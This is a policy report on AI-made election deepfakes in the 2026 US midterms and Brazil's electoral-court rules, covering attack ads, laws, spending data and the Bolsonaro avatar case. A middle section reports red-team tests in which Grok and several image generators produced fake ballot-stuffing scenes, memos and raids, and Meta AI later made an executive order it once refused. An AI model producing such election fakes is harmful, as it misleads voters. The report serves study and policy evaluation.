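The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, released a fake video of Senator Jon Ossoff in November 2025. It showed Ossoff mocking farmers and defending the government shutdown, according to CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*. Ossoff really had voted against ending the shutdown, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one*. Viewers who looked up his vote would have found that it was real, which may have made the invented remarks more believable.

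Georgia had no law against the video, only a proposal for one. Most other states' laws would not have covered it either, because they apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election and the video appeared almost a year before the general election. It is doubtful that the federal impersonation ban applied, because the campaign posted the video on its own X account and labeled it a spoof in a small notice. The FEC also lacked the quorum to decide the question. It is unclear which tool the campaign used, and X is not known to have taken any action.

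In August 2026, Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a video on X in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to every illegal immigrant. Cooke never said this. On 30 September her lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter objecting to a "pattern" of such videos, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). A cease-and-desist letter is a formal demand that usually threatens a lawsuit, but the recipient can ignore it. Van Orden replied with an AI-generated video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist".

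Wisconsin's disclosure law is broader than most. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that it covers communications "made to influence the outcome of an election" and is not explicitly about deception, so Van Orden could not avoid it just by calling the video an obvious joke. It is less clear whether the law covers a post that costs nothing to publish. Walker mentions no label on the video and no action by state officials. The article still linked to the August post on 2 October, so X had apparently left it up for at least a month.

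### Two Texas ads and the 30-day window

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican Senate nominee, used a realistic AI ad that combined real and inaccurate statements from his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. It may be the ad that Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) described as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

An ordinary AI label shows viewers that Talarico did not record the footage, but not which of the sentences he really said. Someone who recognizes one genuine quotation could reasonably assume the others are genuine too.

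Texas's ban on deepfake videos covers only the 30 days before an election. For the vote on 3 November, that period began on 4 October, so a Texas campaign could show a deepfake throughout September and withdraw it before then. Walker described Paxton's ad on 2 October. If the ad was still running on 4 October or later, prosecutors would have had to prove an intent to deceive. There is no known prosecution.

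Timing also mattered in a complaint against Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor. His campaign ran AI-generated ads that showed his Democratic opponent, state representative Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September, arguing that the 30 days should count back from the start of early voting. Early voting in Texas starts about two weeks before election day, so her reading would have moved the start of the ban into September. Her reading makes practical sense, since a law meant to protect voters from last-minute fakes should protect those who vote early. But courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

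Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" and later removed the ads. Walker does not report whether the complaint prompted the removal. Few viewers can have believed that Goodwin owned such a shirt, so Patrick's ad was probably less deceptive than Paxton's, though it was the one that led to a criminal complaint.

Candidates in other states had even less legal protection. An ad in Louisiana's Republican Senate primary depicted a candidate busing undocumented immigrants to polling places. Louisiana's new labeling law excludes federal candidates, so it could not have helped the candidate. In North Carolina, which has no law against using AI in campaign ads, the Democratic challenger Jessica Bichler sent state senator Michael Lee a cease-and-desist letter over his AI-generated ads.

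Democrats made such ads too. In October, the Senate candidate Scott Colom released one with a fictional version of his Republican opponent, Cindy Hyde-Smith, according to *Scott Colom’s AI Video of Cindy Hyde-Smith Raises Concerns About Deception* (Harrison, 2026).

Television stations could do little about candidates' own ads, because federal law requires broadcasters to carry them uncensored. Exposing fakes may not deter their makers, either. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that such ads can work even on viewers who know they are fake.

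### How much AI campaigns used

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, looks for ads made at least partly with AI and totals what sponsors spent to run them. Its October figures appear in Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) and in Fortune's article. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter, gives a later, larger total. Gueorguieva and colleagues instead ran AI detectors on candidates' websites, emails and posts.

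| Count | Period | Amount of AI content | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wesleyan Media Project, September | 2026 election cycle, to early September | 164 ads, nearly $80 million | About 70% had none |
| Wesleyan Media Project, October | 2026 election cycle, to 11 October | 220 ads, $137 million | More than 70% had none |
| Nieman Lab | 2026 midterms | $187 million | – |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 7.6% of about 30,000 texts and 6.1% of about 105,000 images | None in 505 posts on X with images flagged as AI |

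In the roughly five weeks between the two Wesleyan counts, the number of ads rose by a third and spending rose by about 70%, so sponsors were spending more per ad on average as the election approached.

These totals don't show how much campaigns spent on fake opponents. Fortune reported that some ads used AI only in place of stock footage, so the totals can include all the spending on an ad with a generated picture of a factory. They also leave out videos that cost nothing to distribute, such as Van Orden's post on X.

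Nieman Lab reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, which implies that 2024 spending was at most about $60,000. AI advertising clearly grew enormously, but the exact multiple isn't very informative, because the 2024 figure is so low that it may partly reflect how few AI ads anyone identified that year.

About 90% of the AI ads in Nieman Lab's article came from Republican-affiliated groups, but Gueorguieva and colleagues found only about 5% more AI content among Republicans than among Democrats in candidates' ordinary websites, emails and posts. The parties may therefore have differed more in their willingness to put AI in paid ads in 2026 than in whether they used it at all. However, the two sources cover different periods, and Republicans could have changed their habits in 2026. In ordinary content, incumbents used about 20% less AI than challengers, a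 larger gap than the one between the parties.

The 6.1% figure for images is uncertain. The researchers tested their image detector, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 images that an earlier study had labeled, half of them as AI-generated. The detector wrongly flagged genuine images amounting to 5.2% of the set and missed AI-generated images amounting to 16.5%. Since each kind made up half the set, it flagged about 1 in 10 genuine images and missed about a third of the AI-generated ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would have flagged more than 6.1% of the campaigns' images even if none were AI-generated. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the campaign images, but the study does not establish how much lower. Because the detector can also miss AI-generated images, the true share could be higher or lower than 6.1%.

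The same problem affects the finding on disclosure. Two of the researchers checked 505 randomly chosen X posts whose images the detector had flagged, and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform. Some of those images may have been ordinary photographs, and many of the others probably needed no label. Still, finding none in 505 posts suggests that campaigns hardly ever disclose AI use voluntarily. The researchers found only one statement that a site contained AI-generated content across all the websites they searched.

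Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In an experiment by Matthew Dempsey that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign material rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy. A campaign can therefore lose support by labeling even a harmless picture, and it runs little risk of a penalty if it discloses nothing.

### The Brennan Center's tests

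The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI tools between February and August 2026 to see whether they would reject false claims about elections or help spread them. It tested the image generators again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes both rounds.

The center first tested six chatbots in text, using the profiles and social media posts of people who deny election results to present false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud. All six rejected the claims, even under pressure. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2026) in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that he had expected the chatbots to give in to a persistent user.

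Half of the responses contained an inaccurate detail or a bad citation. Anthropic's Claude, for example, correctly said that bribing a single worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

The researchers then asked chatbots to write a large batch of instructions for producing fake evidence. Most refused, but xAI's Grok complied, even though it warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest. Every image, video or audio tool in the study then produced some convincing fakes, including fakes of a person stuffing a drop box with ballots, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive.

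In October the center repeated the image requests, and Ahmed and Doyle (2026) concluded in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one of six companies had made real safety improvements.

| Image generator | First round, 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes, and its faster version was less strict than its slower one | Drew cartoons instead; the slower version refused to make a fake federal memo at all |
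| Gemini | Made realistic fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Little change |

The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article fits Meta AI best, because Meta AI is the only generator known to have refused a request and later fulfilled it. Gemini had already made fakes in the spring, but they are now harder to recognize because they no longer carry a visible watermark. The retest also independently confirmed that ChatGPT now responds to such requests with cartoons, as OpenAI had announced that month.

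Some refusals were only partial. When the researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed considers this a weak barrier because a user can easily reverse the change, and suggests that an outright refusal might sometimes be better.

Neither Ahmed nor Norden gives refusal rates. Norden said only that every tool had produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive images or other media. This shows that all the safeguards sometimes failed, but not whether one company's tool failed twice as often as another's. In an earlier test, *Fake Image Factories*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 prompts in 2024 on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. That figure can't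 serve as a baseline for 2026, because the prompts, most of the tools and the standards for judging the images were different.

Another limitation is that the Brennan Center's published examples mostly show supposed election fraud rather than a candidate saying something, and a company can block one and allow the other. Robinson's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself You Can Too* describes a test closer to the attack ads, in which Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators for images of 15 public figures and found inconsistent restrictions. But that test covered still images, while Paxton, Collins and Van Orden used video.

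### Anthropic's 600 prompts

Anthropic's own results, published in April 2026, look much better. The company gave its models 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign content. A model passed if it declined the harmful requests and helped with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but one of the 600 requests.

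The legitimate requests are useful because they lower the score of a model that refuses too much. A model that refused to discuss elections at all would get a perfect score on the harmful requests but only 50% overall. The Brennan Center's image test has no such check, so a generator could do well on it by refusing every picture of a ballot, including one for a county's voting guide.

Attempts at misuse succeeded more often when they were spread over a longer conversation. Anthropic simulated conversations in which someone tries step by step to organize an influence operation, for instance with fake personas. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of these tests and Opus 4.7 in 94%. Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such an operation without human help. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and another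 model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks, so the refusals come from training and safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

These scores and the Brennan Center's results could both be right. Anthropic's test covered text because Claude produces no images, and the Brennan Center also found the chatbots' written answers to false claims fairly robust. The two organizations would disagree more about accuracy. The Brennan Center counts Claude's mistake about party observers as an error, but Anthropic could consider the same answer appropriate because it rejected the conspiracy theory.

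Providers also test their models against their own rules. Anthropic treats requests for campaign content as legitimate, while OpenAI bans some of that content when a campaign produces it at scale. So two companies could both score 100% on their own tests even if their models responded in opposite ways to the same request. An outside tester can apply one standard to every company, though the companies may not agree with that standard.

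Outsiders also choose different prompts. Anthropic based its 600 prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, which is a sensible way to estimate ordinary performance. But a company that knows what its test contains can improve its model on those requests, even unintentionally. The Brennan Center was looking for failures and kept trying, as a determined user would, so its method is better for showing whether a safeguard can fail than for measuring how often it does. Each organization has an interest in its result, since Anthropic sells the model it tested and the Brennan Center wants stricter rules.

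If the 300 harmful prompts were a random sample of the harmful requests Claude receives, a perfect score would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. People who want to mislead voters also don't send random requests, because they repeat whatever works.

Outside tests can also make a provider look worse than it is. Anthropic adds monitoring once a model is in use, and a company may close an account after it has produced a fake. A researcher who receives a convincing image can't tell whether a reviewer would have suspended a real campaign's account the next day. A suspension would come too late to stop the first fake, but it could prevent a second.

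### Watermarks in practice

Since 2 August 2026, the California AI Transparency Act has required companies to put hidden data in the images their tools generate to show that AI made them, and to give the public a free detection tool. But the law does not require one company's tool to read another company's hidden data. OpenAI's detector, for example, may not recognize a picture from Gemini, according to Norden. A voter who doesn't know where a picture came from might have to try several detectors.

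Many voters would ask a chatbot instead. In the Brennan Center's first round of tests, chatbots were bad at recognizing AI-generated images, including their own, and sometimes credited fakes to real photographers or linked them to real events. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the new law made little difference at first because most chatbots do not look for the labels. Norden said that Gemini was the only chatbot tested after 2 August that read the hidden data and improved. It was also more careful about its conclusions, explaining what it had found in the file and advising the user to check other sources.

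That caution is right, since a missing mark proves very little. The person who posted the image may have removed the mark or used a tool that adds none. Finding a mark is much stronger evidence.

An invisible mark doesn't warn people who see a fake on television or on a phone. Gemini's visible watermark could have warned them, but Google dropped it between the spring and October. Social networks could turn the hidden data into visible labels. Meta's election plan includes doing this with C2PA data and similar signals, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, reviewed six social networks and found that they disclose little about how their AI features work or how they test them. Outsiders can't easily tell how many marked files get a label.

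### Tracing an ad to a tool

The October retest shows that the companies' safeguards are inconsistent. A campaign or anyone else blocked by OpenAI's safeguards can try another company's product, so OpenAI's improvement gives voters only limited protection.

Walker names no AI tool for any of the attack ads, so readers cannot conclude that the ads came from the companies that did worst in the tests. Paxton's campaign may have used a commercial video generator, an open-weight model or a production company that combined several tools. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether a provider failed to enforce its rules, had no rule that applied or had nothing to do with the ad.

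The providers are better placed to find out. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated news stories. It could similarly search its records for requests to animate Ossoff's portrait. OpenAI or another company may have done so, but none has published the result.

Campaign spending reports provide a little more evidence. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools. Fourteen had paid OpenAI, which permits some campaign uses, and one had paid Anthropic. Only four had paid for tools that generate images or other graphics, including Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Midjourney bans campaign images, so it would have an obvious reason to look into a payment from a campaign, though the payment alone would not show what the campaign made. Most campaigns that used a free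 tool or hired a consultant who paid for the software would report no such payment.

Two states have rules that could fill the gap. Colorado requires election deepfakes to carry data identifying the tool that made them and the date and time they were made. Washington requires campaigns to disclose the vendors they pay for ads that contain synthetic media. If a rule like Colorado's had applied to the 2026 attack ads and the campaigns had obeyed it, Ossoff, Cooke and Talarico could at least have identified the company behind the tool and complained to it.

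## Brazil, where an electoral court makes the rules

Since 2024, Brazil has banned campaigns from running chatbots that pose as candidates, even with the candidate's consent and a clear label. The ban comes from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE, its Portuguese initials), which runs elections, writes the detailed rules for campaigning and judges disputes under them. In 2026 the court had to decide whether its rules covered a video in which an AI-generated avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsed his son Flávio for president. Bolsonaro was under house arrest and barred from public communication at the time.

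### The court and its power to make rules

The TSE has seven members. Three are justices of the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, two come from the next court down, and two are lawyers the president appoints from lists the Supreme Court draws up. Regional electoral courts decide most local disputes, while the TSE hears appeals and handles presidential elections directly.

Congress gave the TSE its power to make rules. The Electoral Code and the Elections Law of 1997 require the court to issue the instructions needed to carry them out, and the 1997 law sets a deadline of 5 March in each election year. Most of the AI rules date from *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), adopted before that year's municipal elections. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) tightened them for the presidential election.

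The court consulted the public before the 2026 revision, holding a hearing in February and receiving 326 suggestions about the advertising rules. The TSE's *Contribuições SRE* prints suggestions beside the draft text and the court's response, which is sometimes just "Não acatada" (not accepted). The justices approved the revision unanimously on 2 March, three days before the deadline.

### What the rules say about avatars

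Article 9-B, paragraph 3, allows campaigns to communicate with people through labeled chatbots and avatars, but forbids any simulation of conversation with the candidate or another real person ("vedada qualquer simulação de interlocução com a pessoa candidata ou outra pessoa real").

Clark Dean's authorized chatbot in Georgia and DonBot, the unauthorized imitation of a Virginia congressman, would therefore both be illegal in Brazil. The Wisconsin texting bot that introduced itself as a virtual assistant would probably be legal. In this respect the court is more permissive than OpenAI, whose policy bans all public-facing campaign chatbots, including those of its Brazilian customers.

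Article 9-C, paragraph 1, prohibits using deepfakes to help or harm a candidacy. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. It applies "ainda que mediante autorização" (even with authorization), and the paragraph makes no exception for labeled content. A candidate who violates the ban can be struck off the ballot or, after winning, removed from office.

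Campaign advertising must prominently label other AI-made images and sounds as artificial and name the technology that produced them. The TSE exempted ordinary retouching, logos and the customary composite photographs of candidates beside their allies.

The 2026 revision added a blackout. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the revision, said the aim was to exclude "unwanted surprises" at the most critical time. The blackout also stops candidates from posting new, labeled AI videos of themselves.

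### What the court requires of companies

Most of these duties fall on "application providers", a broad term for online services that includes social networks and companies offering AI systems. They must take down AI content that breaks the labeling rules or the bans. If they don't remove it immediately during the election period, they share legal responsibility for it with the person who posted it. Section 230 generally rules out this kind of liability in the United States.

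The TSE also made rules in 2026 for what chatbots tell voters. A company's AI system may not rank candidates, recommend one or express a preference, even when the user asks. It may not create sexual images of candidates or write campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women. But the revision does not require AI companies to refuse every request for a realistic video of a candidate. The court still regulates ordinary deepfakes mainly through the people and services that spread them.

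Companies had to write compliance plans with measurable indicators and deadlines, and give candidates and parties a way to report violations. A company cannot register to sell political advertising without such a plan.

The rule on voting advice proved hard to enforce. Telecom Live's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that six months before the election, chatbots were still answering questions about who was the best candidate. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) has monitored AI systems by asking them whom to vote for, once in March, before the ban took effect, and again in May for its *Boca de IA* (2026). The court is not known to have punished an AI company for such an answer.

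Under one change, a judge can require the person who published a video to prove that it is lawful if the complainant would find it excessively difficult to prove that it is fake. The publisher must then explain where AI was used in making the video and show that the information in it is true. Under California's 2026 law, by contrast, plaintiffs must prove their case by clear and convincing evidence.

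### The avatar at the convention

On 25 July 2026, the Liberal Party held its national convention in São Paulo to nominate Senator Flávio Bolsonaro to run against President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The senator's father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, was serving a sentence of 27 years and three months for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who supervised the sentence, had barred him from using social media, even through other people, and had banned the posting of videos and photographs of him, according to Correio Braziliense (2026).

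The avatar appeared on a large screen and spoke for 46 seconds. It began by saying that it was an AI simulation of Bolsonaro's image and voice, according to Stan's *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway* (2026). It then told delegates that he was "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked them to receive Flávio "with open arms", according to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts* (2026). The party also streamed the convention on YouTube.

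The avatar depicted Jair Bolsonaro, who was endorsing a candidate but not running himself. The Brazilian rules protect any real person from imitation, so his not being a candidate made no difference. But it did raise the question of whose speech the message was.

Moraes gave the lawyers for Flávio's father 48 hours to say whether he had authorized the video. If he had, he might have broken the order against communicating through others. If not, the campaign had attributed an endorsement to a man who could not publicly confirm or deny it. Correio Braziliense's *Vídeo de IA* (2026) pointed out that a yes could put him in breach of the terms of his house arrest, while a no would hurt Flávio's campaign.

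Bolsonaro's lawyers answered that he had not authorized the use of his image, but that his sons had always used it because he trusted them. Gullino (2026), in *Defesa de Bolsonaro nega a Moraes autorização de uso de imagem*, reported this reply on 29 July, four days after the convention. The lawyers carefully denied specific consent while suggesting that he would not have objected. There is no known ruling on whether the video violated Moraes's order.

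Flávio's lawyers told the TSE that he could use AI without the approval of the person portrayed, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Flávio Bolsonaro defende ao TSE uso de IA sem aval* (2026). This was consistent with his father's denial but did not address the deepfake ban, which applies whether or not the person has agreed.

A truthful and openly artificial video can still violate article 9-C, because the article's paragraph on deepfakes does not mention falsehood. Stan argued that the avatar's opening confession avoided the deepfake rules because their purpose was to catch lies, but that describes the main part of the article, which prohibits manipulated content that spreads falsehoods.

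### The complaint and the ruling of 1 September

Brazil of Hope, a federation of Lula's Workers' Party and two allies, complained to the TSE. It asked the court to have the video taken down, arguing that it was an illegal use of AI and that Flávio was campaigning before the official start date, according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). Flávio replied that a party convention was not electoral advertising.

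The court had not settled on an interpretation of its own rules. In mid-August, while the case was pending, the justices planned a meeting to seek a consensus on AI (Agência Brasil, *TSE se reúne nesta quinta em busca de consenso sobre IA*, 2026). The court's interpretation could affect more than 50 other cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026), including some about fake endorsements and polls that never took place.

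On 1 September the court voted 4–3 not to fine Flávio. Nunes Marques, by then its president, wrote that a message of support for party members "is not necessarily to be confused with propaganda directed at the electorate" (quoted in Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*). He thought that streaming the convention did not change this and that the avatar had not explicitly asked for votes. André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira agreed with him. The dissenters thought the AI manipulation mattered whether or not the avatar explicitly asked for votes.

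In a separate 5–2 vote, the court defined a deepfake. According to AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026), the definition covers AI content realistic enough to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or speech. The majority also held that the ban applies only to electoral advertising. The resolution partly supports this reading, because the deepfake paragraph is in an article about advertising. But another article extends the AI rules to political content published outside the campaign period, so the early date was not enough to excuse the video, and the majority had to rely mainly on the video's intended audience.

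That is the weakest part of the decision. A party that puts a convention on YouTube wants voters to see it, and the avatar's request to welcome Flávio as a candidate worked as well on them as on delegates. The loophole mattered little in 2026 because the legal period for conventions had ended on 5 August, but parties could use it at their next conventions unless the court changes the rule.

The ruling did not approve such avatars for the rest of the campaign. If Flávio had put the same realistic video in a television commercial in September, the ban would have covered it even though the avatar said it was AI-generated, and his father's consent would not have changed that. The definition of a deepfake excludes obvious cartoons. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) explains that the content must be realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording.

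The first round of voting took place on 4 October. Neither court is known to have reopened the case since, so the September decision remains the outcome. No AI company is known to have acted against the video's maker.

### How fast the court acts

The TSE ruled on the avatar 38 days after the convention and 33 days before the first round. If a complainant asks for urgent action, a single justice can order a post removed before the court decides the case.

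One such order came in a case that the Liberal Party brought against Lindbergh Farias, a congressman who supports Lula. In June, Farias had posted an AI video on Instagram that showed Lula's team beating Flávio's at football. The caption linked the Bolsonaros to organized crime. The TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) upheld an order by Mendonça that gave Instagram 24 hours to remove the post. Farias also risked a daily fine if he posted the video again without a clear AI label.

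The order was narrower than the party wanted. Mendonça refused to make platforms block copies automatically or remove similar content elsewhere, because such measures could also block legitimate criticism and journalism. He stressed that Farias could keep attacking Flávio, even harshly. He objected to realistic figures that some viewers might take for the real people, and he did not think the video's playful tone removed that risk.

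Farias could apparently post the video again with a label, although the deepfake ban has no exception for labels. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques voted for the order but went further, writing that inventing speech for someone is illegal even if it deceives nobody and is meant to help the person. On that view, the Bolsonaro avatar would have been hard to defend.

Removal within 24 hours of an order is quick by American standards, but a complainant must first get the order. Farias posted his video on 13 June, and it had about 30,600 views by the time of the complaint. The full court confirmed the order on 14 August. Judges can set a shorter deadline for falsehoods about the voting system that the TSE has already ordered removed.

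Final judgments can take much longer. On 8 May 2026, about a year and a half after the election, the TSE (2026) rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, in a case about a deepfake.

No full-year count of the TSE's own AI decisions is known, and the best available figure covers all of Brazil's electoral courts. Researchers at the Observatory of Elections and Technology and the legal database Jusbrasil found 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020 and a 356% increase in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). They counted before the October vote, so the final total must be higher, though a single video can lead to several decisions as a case moves through appeals. Even so, Brazil's courts have decided hundreds of these disputes, while no conviction or damages award is known under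 any American state's election deepfake law.

### Whether the court has too much power

The main criticism is that the same court writes the rules, interprets them and punishes people who break them. In September, during the campaign, it changed what its deepfake ban meant in practice, when candidates had already made videos and dozens of cases were pending. A legislature that wrote an unclear law would have to leave its interpretation to someone else. The court can also impose a penalty as severe as removing a winner over a deepfake, which overrides the voters.

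Critics on the right distrust the court for political reasons too. In 2023 it barred Jair Bolsonaro from office until 2030, and his supporters accuse it of targeting their movement. The 2026 cases do not fit that accusation well, because the court let Flávio's avatar go unpunished and ordered the removal of a video by an ally of Lula. The cases do not clearly show bias in the other direction either. Although Jair Bolsonaro appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, Lula appointed Toffoli, who voted with them, and all seven justices supported the order against Farias.

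Moraes was not on the TSE in 2026, but he was questioning the Bolsonaros about the avatar while the TSE was considering the same video. Jornal de Brasília's *Avatar de Bolsonaro causa atrito entre TSE e STF* (2026) reports that justices feared his interference could harm efforts against false news before the election.

Civil-society researchers have been less hostile. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) found both "important advances" and "problematic points" in the revision.

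The court's defenders reply that Brazil's Congress chose to give it this power and could take it back. One of the court's justices argued in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) that this arrangement allowed the court to respond to new technology faster than Congress could through ordinary legislation. The timing supports him, since Brazil had binding rules on campaign avatars before its 2024 elections, while the US Congress still has not passed a law on them.

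Speed is a better reason to let the court write rules than to let it also judge every case. The Supreme Court provides some outside control because it can review TSE decisions on constitutional grounds. But three of the seven TSE members also sit on the Supreme Court, so the review is less independent than it sounds.

The court's openness is a stronger defense. Its judgments name the justices and give their reasons, including any dissents. The 2024 resolution requires the court to keep a public database of its rulings on election falsehoods, including those in which it refused to remove content. In July, TSE (2026) promoted the database as a way to make the court's work more transparent. Someone who thinks the court favors one party can therefore look for evidence in its decisions.

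### What the United States could copy

The First Amendment rules out much of the Brazilian system, but few of its procedures depend on banning anyone's speech.

| Brazilian feature | Could an American government adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Ban on authorized, labeled avatars | Almost certainly not |
| Blackout on labeled AI content around the vote | Almost certainly not |
| Quick orders to remove a political video before trial | Only in rare cases, because courts strongly disfavor prior restraints |
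| Liability for platforms that leave content up | Not without a change to Section 230, and perhaps not even then |
| Ban on chatbots recommending candidates | Doubtful, because it restricts political content |
| Public database of decisions, including refusals | Yes |
| Deadlines for writing rules and deciding complaints | Yes |
| Written reasons and a right of appeal | Yes |

Congress could, for example, require the FEC to decide complaints about deepfakes within a fixed time before an election. The FEC would also need a quorum to decide them. The TSE has substitute justices who can sit when a regular member is absent.

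Brazil also requires platforms to provide some of these protections themselves. When a platform removes certain illegal election content, such as false claims that discredit the voting machines, without a court order, the TSE requires it to tell the user why and allow an appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post. An American AI company could promise its customers reasons, a deadline and an outside appeal without waiting for a law.

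## Whether private terms of service should govern election speech

The rules on candidate avatars differ most when the avatar deceives nobody. The table applies OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's rules and three kinds of American law to four avatars of a candidate for Congress. In the table, "federal law" means section 30124, the ban on fraudulently speaking for a candidate. The supporter has no tie to the candidate's campaign, and the parodist is not campaigning for anyone.

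| Avatar | OpenAI | Anthropic | Federal law | State disclosure law | State prohibition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own labeled bot | Banned | Apparently allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in Minnesota, because the candidate consented |
| Supporter's labeled bot, made without the candidate's consent | Banned | Unclear | Allowed, unless it fraudulently raises money in the candidate's name | Allowed | Doubtful if the voice or face is realistic |
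| Rival's unlabeled deepfake | Banned | Banned | Doubtful | Illegal, often only near an election | Illegal, often only near an election, if prosecutors can prove intent |
| Parody | Allowed if nobody could take it for the real person | Allowed if clearly disclosed | Allowed | Usually exempt, sometimes only with a label | Probably allowed if nobody could take it for real |

Most state deepfake laws cover only sound and pictures, so a text chatbot would usually fall outside the last two columns. Claude doesn't produce sound or pictures, so Anthropic's ban on the rival's deepfake would matter only if Claude wrote the script.

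OpenAI's rules are stricter than the law on a candidate's own bot, and usually on a supporter's. American election law allows a candidate to hire twenty people to answer voters' emails in her name, or to give the job to a labeled bot, but OpenAI doesn't allow her to build that bot on its models. Powers Gardner and Cleland argue that conduct that is legal without AI should generally stay legal when someone uses AI. Their advice was for legislators and doesn't bind OpenAI, but the company's ban is a clear example of the approach they oppose.

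Some deceptive avatars may break no company policy or law. Suppose an outside group had used an open-weight model in the fall of 2025 to make an unlabeled video of a candidate in the 2026 midterms. No provider would have had an account to close. Section 30124 would not have covered the group unless it raised money fraudulently, and most state laws would not have applied so long before the election. Yet a candidate can't get OpenAI's help with a truthful, labeled bot, which would be far less harmful than such a video.

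### The case for private rules

Companies can enforce their own rules faster than courts or agencies can act. OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot about a day after The Washington Post asked about the bot. Brazil's electoral court, which is fast for a court, took 38 days to rule on the Bolsonaro avatar, and the FEC took 14 months to decide not to write a rule. A fake can do most of its harm in a few days, so a slow remedy often comes too late. But OpenAI was fast partly because it did not have to hear the other side first, and a candidate can lose the last days of a campaign to a wrong decision made that quickly.

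A provider also has technical powers that no court has. It can prevent an avatar from being made by training its model to refuse the request, and it can switch off a bot without finding out who owns it, whereas a prosecutor has to identify a suspect and prove intent. The provider's powers apply only to its own systems, so they are strongest against customers who use their own names and weakest against people who run open-weight models in private.

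Because the First Amendment does not bind companies, OpenAI can ban campaign chatbots without proving deception, intent or harm. That makes the ban easier to enforce, but courts have good reason to hold states to a higher standard, because officials who decide what candidates may say can use that power to stay in office. A company's ban is less dangerous because it leaves a candidate free to say the same things by other means.

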